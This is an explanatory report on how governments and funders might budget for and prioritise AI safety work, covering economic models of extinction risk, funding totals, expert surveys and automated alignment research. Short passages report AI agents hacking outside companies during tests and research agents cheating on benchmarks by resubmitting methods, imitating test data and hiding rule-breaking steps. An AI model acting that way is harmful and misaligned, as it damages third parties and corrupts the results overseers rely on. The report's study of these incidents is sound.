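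They also claim, too strongly, that the high stakes make almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome worth its cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the regulator will need an emergency rule in the next ten years, each month without the rule would cost $100 million, and preparation would let the regulator issue it a year sooner. The expected saving is $120 million, so preparation is worth up to $12 million a year. A larger danger would justify a larger budget, but the regulator would still have to choose what to spend it on.

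A regulator with few staff could begin by hiring people who can test models' hacking abilities. Its decisions about the release of downloadable models are the hardest to reverse, and without its own testers it would have to rely on the developer's word or on other governments' tests.

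## How much to spend on safety, and on which harms

Government testing competes for money with inspections, safety research and everything else a country buys. Economists have tried to calculate how much growth a society should give up, and how much it should spend directly, to make AI safer. Their answers range from nothing to a large share of national income. Funders also have to divide whatever is spent between harms already on record and harms that may come later.

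### How much growth is worth a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so people should accept the risk.

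As people get richer, they value a year of life more. Once they value it at ten times their yearly consumption, the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and they should stop. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the outset, which is more than the gain from growth, so they should never start.

How long they should continue depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

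Economists often assume a sharper curve, with a "risk aversion" of 2, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer. On that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it implies that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

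Jones's second model has a single chance of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI system. They should adopt it if the value of the future with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds the value of the future without it. These are the results for a risk aversion of 2, with values in years of today's consumption per person:

| Scenario | Value of the future if humanity survives | Highest acceptable risk |
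|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 325 | |
| AI brings 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Even infinite consumption is worth little in this model because wellbeing is already near its maximum. Longer lives are worth far more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a 29% chance of extinction in exchange. This gives regulators a reason to give health benefits more weight than income gains when a system might also cause a catastrophe.

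Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. When Jones discounts the future less, the risk he finds acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

These limits compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a risk within them can still be worth reducing first. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out delay and safety research. Suppose AI would bring fast growth and halve the death rate, at a 20% risk of extinction. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 458, or 366, compared with 325 for never adopting it. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%, waiting is better still. The ten years without AI are worth 55 and the future after them 376, so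 waiting is worth 55 + 0.9 × 376, or 394.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits.

### What 1% of GDP would have to achieve

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile under most assumptions, even without counting future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

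The basic argument needs only a value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. However, people should pay this much only to remove the whole risk, and the spending may remove only part of it.

We can also work backwards from the cost. Spending 1% of GDP on safety costs $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over ten years. If we value a life at $10 million, the spending is worth it only if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least $8,500 ÷ $10 million, or 0.085 percentage points. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the spending must remove 1.7% of that risk. If the chance is 1%, it must remove 8.5% of the risk, and if the chance is 0.1%, it must remove 85%.

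In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in this model is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, in which the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

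These shares look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare one year's cost with the risk reduction from ten years of spending. The last column below shows the results when all ten years of cost are counted and Jones's other assumptions are unchanged.

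| Assumptions | Best share of GDP, according to Jones | Best share with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, instead of half | 5.9% | 0% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 2.7% |

In Jones's results, the share of GDP worth spending on safety falls most when less of the risk is removable and rises most when a future generation counts. In the recalculation, the size of the risk matters most. A risk of 1% or 2% justifies no spending, but a risk of 5% justifies 8.3% of GDP. Spending 1% of GDP breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion therefore holds if those researchers are right, but it doesn't follow from the 1% risk in his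 baseline.

Both versions also depend on a guess about how much safety the money can buy, which nobody has measured. The guess may be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since people would presumably pay for the cheapest precautions first. Spending $10 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $300 in total, and would pay for itself if it removed 0.3% of a 1% risk. The case for spending $10 billion a year is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 1% of American GDP, about $290 billion a year.

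Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that Jones assumes a superintelligence with its own goals would harm people. He argues that an AI system seeking resources has a reason to spare the people who produce them, much as a ruler who expects to stay in power taxes farmers rather than ruining them. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor escape to a rival one, and the system places no value on future gains.

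This is a reason to lower the estimated risk, but only if people produce something that the system can't get with fewer resources without them. It also doesn't address the risk from people who use AI to build weapons, which Jones includes in the total.

### Paying with computing power

AI companies use computing power as well as money for safety work. In two papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan modelled how a company might divide its chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research.

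*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* starts with a company whose AI has just automated software engineering. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that people would permanently lose control of it. A regulator caps the monthly risk of this catastrophe, but allows at most a year's delay so that a rival country can't overtake.

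Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's solution, the company puts all its computing power into safety for a year. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so an eighth of the new total can do as much capability research as half of the old total. The company then uses that eighth to follow its original 18-month path and puts the rest into safety research.

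This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss is not spread evenly, because customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule, but it is hard to see how the company would stay in business if it did.

The risk figures come from fitting the model to other people's judgements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 75% figure and judged that strict outside risk assessments would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan represented those assessments as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce the same reduction, each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

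Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. If safety research were as productive as the fitted value, the company could meet both limits after seven and a half months of pure safety work, and customers would lose 4.1% of five years' services. The 8% figure assumes research is 69% as productive as that. If it were less than 57% as productive, no policy could meet both limits. Since nobody knows the true productivity, the model is more useful for showing what a regulator would need to find out than for predicting the risk.

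In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which uses of computing power a company should cut to make room for safety research. The company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. If it moves computing power from customers to safety until customers have lost 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In both cases the accumulated danger falls by almost half, mainly because of how productive Gan assumes safety research to be.

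Capability research should also give up computing power for safety if it uses more than about 64% of the computing power that doesn't go to safety, or if customers could use little of the computing power it frees once development is complete. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, funding safety by slowing capability research would sacrifice less. Gan also finds that safety's share should usually be largest at the start, because knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows.

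### What the world spends now

No reliable public total covers charities, companies and governments together. Charities publish the most data. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders, whose grants add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and puts the 2025 total at $220 million.

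Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), as several countries set up or funded national institutes.

Companies disclose the least. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports an outside count of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count relied on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Every company except xAI called it too low but declined to give its own figure. The count is also out of date, because Anthropic announced at the end of November that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

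Staff numbers also leave out computing power. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). In 2023, the company pledged to use 20% of its existing computing power for research on aligning superintelligence. Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

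Improving safety can take time as well as money. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage.

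These partial figures allow a rough comparison with Jones's recommendation. Even if companies and governments each spent ten times as much as charities, the worldwide total for 2026 would be about $38 billion, or 0.13% of American GDP. That is far below 1%, though more than the $10 billion a year that is easiest to justify. If companies and governments each spend only about as much as charities, the total is around $5 billion, and there is a good case for at least doubling it.

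A sudden increase in safety funding might be hard to spend well. In a scenario by PierreChuzeville, donations from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation raise yearly funding to $6.8 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.9 billion of it responsibly that year. Building enough capacity for the rest takes until 2033. The scenario rests on guesses about share prices and donors' plans, but Anthropic's record stock market debut in November makes a large increase more plausible.

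### Harms on record and harms expected later

Two research communities disagree about which harms to spend money on. Researchers in "AI ethics" tend to work on harms such as discrimination, while those in "AI safety", in the narrow sense, tend to work on dangers from more capable systems.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other groups. They used software to sort the titles and abstracts by topic, then classified the risks and remedies by hand.

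The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with anticipating and reducing risks from AI's capabilities. Researchers in both fields were concerned about systems that outsiders can't inspect, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

The similar number of papers doesn't mean the two fields are the same size, because the counts depend on where the researchers looked. Their selection may also exaggerate the divide, because they excluded safety papers about particular applications, such as power grids. Those papers are probably closer to present harms than the ones they kept.

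Kasirzadeh has since left academia for Google DeepMind, and Jones has also joined an AI company, according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Both published the main arguments described here under university affiliations, but their employers now have a stake in the conclusions of any future work they do on priorities.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about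 immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

This is good evidence that having one of the two worries doesn't make people less concerned about the other. One concern could more easily displace the other in the use of time and money, because an inspector can't spend the same afternoon on deepfakes and on biological weapons. The experiments did not test whether warnings about extinction change how legislatures use their time or how funders divide their grants.

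### The case for each

The most obvious reason to start with recorded harms is that people are already suffering them. Many of these people belong to groups with little power to protect themselves, and waiting for a better theory of AI risk doesn't help them. Work on recorded harms is also easier to correct. If a regulator makes chatbot companies improve their replies to suicidal users, it can measure a year later whether bad replies have become rarer. But if it funds a project to lower the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 0.9%, it will probably see no attack for decades whether or not the project works.

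Later harms could be far larger than those recorded so far, and some would be irreversible. Safety methods have to exist before anyone needs them, so a funder can't wait for the first catastrophe. Companies also have less reason to prevent a catastrophe than an ordinary injury, since they could never pay for all the damage. Jones's baseline counts only people alive today, so the case for spending on later harms doesn't depend on caring about the distant future.

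The choice often depends on how far to trust an estimate of what a project will achieve. Suppose one project reliably prevents 20 deaths. Another costs the same, and an expert says it lowers the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, which would save 100 lives on average. If the second project achieves nothing when the expert is wrong, it is better only if the expert has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. Someone who thinks the chance is lower should choose the first project, even if they care as much about the disaster as someone who trusts the expert.

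Some harms have also moved from predicted to recorded. Until 2026, attacks by AI agents on outside organisations, on the agents' own initiative, were mostly a prediction. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases besides the Hugging Face break-in. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and a Meta model hacked another company after a test gave it internet access by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

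Researchers who study loss of control can now learn from real events, and regulators can begin to calculate how often they occur. But a rate measured in tests is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe, which would require a much more capable system or a much worse failure.

### Work that serves both

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on "bridging problems", which matter to both, rather than attack each other, avoid the disagreement or share conferences without engaging with it. Their results suggest starting with transparency, reproducibility and governance.

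Work that reduces several kinds of harm is easy to undervalue when each field has its own budget. Suppose $10 million for inspecting AI companies' internal records would prevent $8 million of harm from chatbots and $7 million from cyberattacks. Separate chatbot and cyberattack programmes would each reject the inspections, because they cost more than the harm they prevent in either field. Together, the two programmes would prevent $15 million of harm for $10 million.

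Problems that share a label may still need different solutions. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software needs an explanation they can understand and challenge. A tester checking a model for hidden dangerous abilities needs access to its internal workings. Both needs count as transparency, but a method that meets one may be useless for the other. A funder should therefore ask for a separate estimate of what a project would do for each kind of harm before giving it credit for both.

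The regulator with four problems could use the same power to inspect test results and incident records for all of them. For chatbots, its inspectors would look for bad replies to suicidal users, and for cyberattacks they would look for signs that a model can break into networks or escape its tests. The regulator would still need different specialists to interpret the records, but it would have to obtain legal access only once.

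## Choosing which research to fund

A research funder might receive one proposal to improve chatbots' replies to suicidal users and another to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. If it can afford only one, it needs to know in which field the next dollar would do more good, and that may not be the field with the worse problem.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A common method for choosing which research to fund splits the decision into three factors. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines these factors so that multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar.

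- **Scale** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability**, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that people would solve if resources grew by 1%.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

As an equation:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

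Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests asking what doubling the resources would achieve. This might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem where progress is slow.

Here is an invented comparison of the two proposals, each of which asks for $1 million.

| | Chatbots' replies | Weak software |
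|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | $400 million | $5 billion |
| Scale: value of solving 1% | $4 million | $50 million |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% | 5% |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Current spending per year | $5 million | $200 million |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 20% | 0.5% |
| **Good done by the extra $1 million** | **$8 million** | **$1.25 million** |

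The chatbot project does more than six times as much good per dollar as the software project, even though weak software does more than 12 times as much harm. The software project would match it only if doubling the resources solved 32% of the software problem instead of 5%.

### Common errors

The three factors overlap in ordinary speech, so an analyst can easily count one fact twice. She might call software security intractable because thousands of people already work on it and have used up the easy ideas, then mark it down again for being crowded. If she can estimate directly that another $1 million would solve 0.025% of the problem, she should multiply that by the scale without adjusting again for crowding, because her estimate already takes the current $200 million into account.

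*Evaluation Frameworks* describes the three factors as a proxy for a grant's true marginal impact, which is what a funder cares about. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. In the example, neglectedness differs 40-fold between the two projects while tractability differs only twofold, so the budgets largely determine the result. This comparison would be misleading if the chatbot field were small because it had no trained researchers or access to data, since the next million might then achieve very little.

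Multiplying scores can also rank projects in the wrong order. Suppose a committee rates projects from 1 to 5 on each factor and multiplies the ratings. A project with 5 for scale and 2 for tractability gets 10, and a second with 3 for scale and 4 for tractability gets 12. But if each extra point of scale means ten times as much harm, and each extra point of tractability means twice as much progress, the first project has 100 times the scale and a quarter of the tractability, so it is 25 times as good. Scores of this kind are logarithms, so the committee should add them, giving a point of scale about three times the weight of a point of tractability.

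A field's average return can also mislead a funder about what the next dollar will achieve. If a field has spent $20 million and prevented $200 million of harm, its average return is ten to one. But if the first $5 million prevented $150 million of that harm and the most recent $5 million prevented only $4 million, the next dollar will probably prevent less than a dollar of harm. The average can also be too pessimistic. A secure data centre that is 90% complete has protected nothing so far, but spending the last 10% of the budget would deliver the whole benefit.

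### A survey of 53 experts

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated only the areas they knew, about five on average.

The respondents rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

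| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
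| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order could easily have been different. Only three people rated the importance of the leading area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have come sixth.

The raters also differed from row to row, so those who rated weapons tests may simply have been more generous than those who rated monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues take it as a hopeful sign that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but people tend to think well of their own field, which could also explain the result.

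The sixth-ranked area, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, has firmer support than any of the top five. The 16 people who rated it gave it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with little disagreement. A cautious funder could reasonably prefer it to the top-ranked area.

The promise scores are useful for sorting areas into rough groups, but an area with a score of 20 is not necessarily twice as good as one with a score of 10, because strong agreement with a statement does not mean 25% more agreement than plain agreement. Since the tractability question was about additional money, the answers should already reflect how crowded each area is, so multiplying promise by neglectedness would count crowding twice.

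### What the survey left out

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Readers can't judge the value of these 20 areas by their absence from the ranking of the remaining 76. Few respondents worked on them, and a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion suits disasters better than harms spread thinly over many people.

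Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also among the 29. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described oversight of automated AI development as a priority, because developers already used AI for major parts of their own safety work. A funder relying on the survey would have had no score for this subject.

Some areas scored badly because of the size of the hypothetical grant. Controlling access to AI models and hardening their interfaces against theft scored 4.75 for importance, the same as the deception tests in third place, but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. Securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, and ranked 41st. Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers scored 4.00 and 2.75, and ranked 58th.

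Suppose securing a country's AI data centres would cost $200 million over five years and prevent $2 billion of harm. The whole programme would prevent ten dollars of harm for each dollar spent, but a funder that contributes $10 million may achieve nothing if nobody pays the rest. The low tractability scores give small funders reason to be cautious about acting alone. A government could pay for the whole programme, and a charity could pay for the plans that persuade a government to do so.

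O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar division. They would spend smaller sums in the first two years on independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for oversight, and experiments with groups of interacting agents. Larger coordinated programmes on security would follow over two to five years.

Nine of the 15 most promising areas in the survey involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while theories of how deep learning works ranked near the bottom. Testing and monitoring ranked high partly because their results are easy to recognise within two years. But tests don't remove the dangers they find, so their value depends on whether someone has a remedy and the power to apply it. If every funder followed the ranking, the field could end up with excellent tests and few ways to fix the problems they find.

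### Maps and rankings

Another way to set priorities is to gather experts and write down what they agree on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines existing research agendas and was revised after several rounds of comments. It covers three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

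The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. It also names three urgent needs: dealing with growing misuse, making downloadable models safer, and developing tests and controls that still work when a model tries to undermine them. Neither edition scores the priorities or gives their costs.

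This probably made agreement easier, since nobody's field was ranked last. It also makes the document less useful to a funder with $10 million, who still has to choose among the recommendations. On cyber misuse alone, the 2026 edition recommends harder tests, better models of how attackers would behave, defensive tools, faster patching, monitoring of groups of agents, deliberate attempts to retrain open models for harm, and shared incident reports.

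The 2026 edition is more helpful where it identifies what is holding a field back. It describes the science on AI-generated sexual images, including images of children, as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, too little adoption by companies, and safeguards that users can easily remove. For harm to chatbot users' mental health, it recommends trials in real use with a gradual rollout, as in medicine. A funder could conclude that persuading companies to adopt existing detection tools for abusive images would do more good than developing another one, and that research on mental health still lacks basic measurements.

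*Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?* attempts the ranking that the Singapore documents leave out. It takes estimates of each risk's probability and severity from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, and rates from 0 to 10 how well existing tests cover that risk. It then calculates the need for a new benchmark as probability × severity × (10 − coverage).

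| Risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers on social media | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |

On these figures, the world needs a test for echo chambers two and a half times as much as a test for loss of control. That would surprise most people who worry about AI, and it depends on one subjective number, the coverage of 7 that the writers gave loss of control although they knew of hardly any work on it besides one set of tests by Anthropic. With a coverage of 2, loss of control would score 240 and come first.

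The formula also leaves out tractability. The writers marked concentration of power as "unassessable" and gave it a coverage of zero, which produced the second-highest score. A risk that nobody knows how to test can therefore rank near the top of the list for new benchmarks. The writers also score each risk as if a benchmark would eliminate it, but social media companies could ignore a benchmark for echo chambers, particularly if echo chambers keep people on their sites.

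Still, the arithmetic makes the ranking easy to correct. A reader who disagrees with the coverage figure can replace it and see how the ranking changes, which is impossible with a list of priorities without numbers.

### How well can anyone pick?

All of these methods assume that experts can recognise good research before anyone does it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how much experts agree and whether AI models can predict their choices.

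The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement rose to 68% where researchers were strongly confident after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

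The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. Other leading models scored as low as 41%, and nearly all were within the range that guessing would produce. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. The gap between the best model and the humans is probably real, though.

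The models did poorly partly because they favored proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time. This implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs where both answered the same question. Some models also changed their preferences when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals.

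There is reason to be cautious about the human figure too. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, far less than a careful grant review would take. One model wrote every proposal, so they may have been more alike than real applications. Nobody carried out the projects, so agreeing with the experts does not prove that a judgment was right.

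*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to a test against later events. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by six AI models, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete plans. Scoring proposals by how well they match published papers could reward conformity, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. In their ratings, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst.

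The value of good judgement to a funder depends on how much the projects differ. Suppose two projects cost the same, but one would prevent $20 million of harm and the other $10 million. Choosing by coin toss would prevent an expected $15 million of harm. Relying on a reviewer who is right 60% of the time would raise that to $16 million, and one who is right 77% of the time would raise it to $17.7 million. The better reviewer is therefore worth up to $2.7 million more than a coin toss. If the projects would prevent $15 million and $14 million, the same reviewer would add only $270,000.

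A funder could therefore spend its reviewers' time on rejecting weak proposals and assessing large grants. If reviewers still disagree after discussing two small proposals, choosing by lot may take less time than holding another meeting.

### When AI makes some problems cheap to solve

AI agents have done much better at research problems where they can test whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

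Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the model and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the model scored better on this benchmark after retraining with the agents' leading methods than before, and the improvements largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

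For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The contest favored the agents because they could learn from failed attempts and the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

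The costs are more striking than the scores. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, or a little over $6 for each method they tried, not counting the chips used for training. A researcher's idea cost $1,200 if it took the full eight hours.

This success is compatible with the models' poor results on *TASTE*, because an agent that can try 150 methods and measure each one doesn't need to predict which is best. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Judgement about ideas matters most when a trial takes a year and costs $1 million.

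The agents have made measurable faults more tractable, which is at first a reason to spend more on them. But rapid progress soon reduces the scale of what remains. Suppose agents solved 40% of the chatbot problem in the earlier example, cutting the yearly harm from $400 million to $240 million. If nothing else changed, the next $1 million would do $4.8 million of good instead of $8 million.

People's time then becomes more valuable on other tasks. In this experiment, people still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and the quality of the benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A funder could therefore pay clinicians to help build several independent tests of how chatbots reply to suicidal users, then let agents search for ways to pass them. Researchers would also have to check whether the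 improved replies help real users, because no benchmark can settle that.

Other problems have no good test. Chen and colleagues' examples are supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge and getting a model to reveal what it knows. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated the second problem 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. Agents are riskier to use on these problems because people might not notice their mistakes. The case for paying human researchers is therefore strongest for the problems where progress is slowest and hardest to show to a donor.

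The agents also need supervision on measurable problems. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, though the monitoring may have missed others. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

### Side effects of safety research

Safety research can do harm as well as good. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that research in the top-ranked area, which forecasts a model's new abilities, could also help developers produce those abilities. The respondent suggested supporting independent researchers and universities. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour systems outside direct government control.

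A small speed-up in AI development can cancel most of a safety project's benefit. As an invented example, suppose AI will be able to attack payment systems in five years, and better defences will end the danger in fifteen. During the ten years between, the expected loss is $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total. A research project would lower the yearly loss by 10%, saving $100 million. If it also helped developers reach the dangerous ability a year earlier, there would be 11 years of danger at $90 million each, or $990 million. The project would then save only $10 million, and would do more harm than good if it cost more than that.

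The earlier arrival might also bring benefits, such as better tools for defenders, which should be counted too. The speed-up counts only if developers would not have made the same discovery just as soon without the grant. Because they have strong commercial reasons to look for methods that make models more capable, funding such work may change little. A grant for methods that only make models safer is more likely to produce something that would not otherwise exist, since developers have less reason to look for them.

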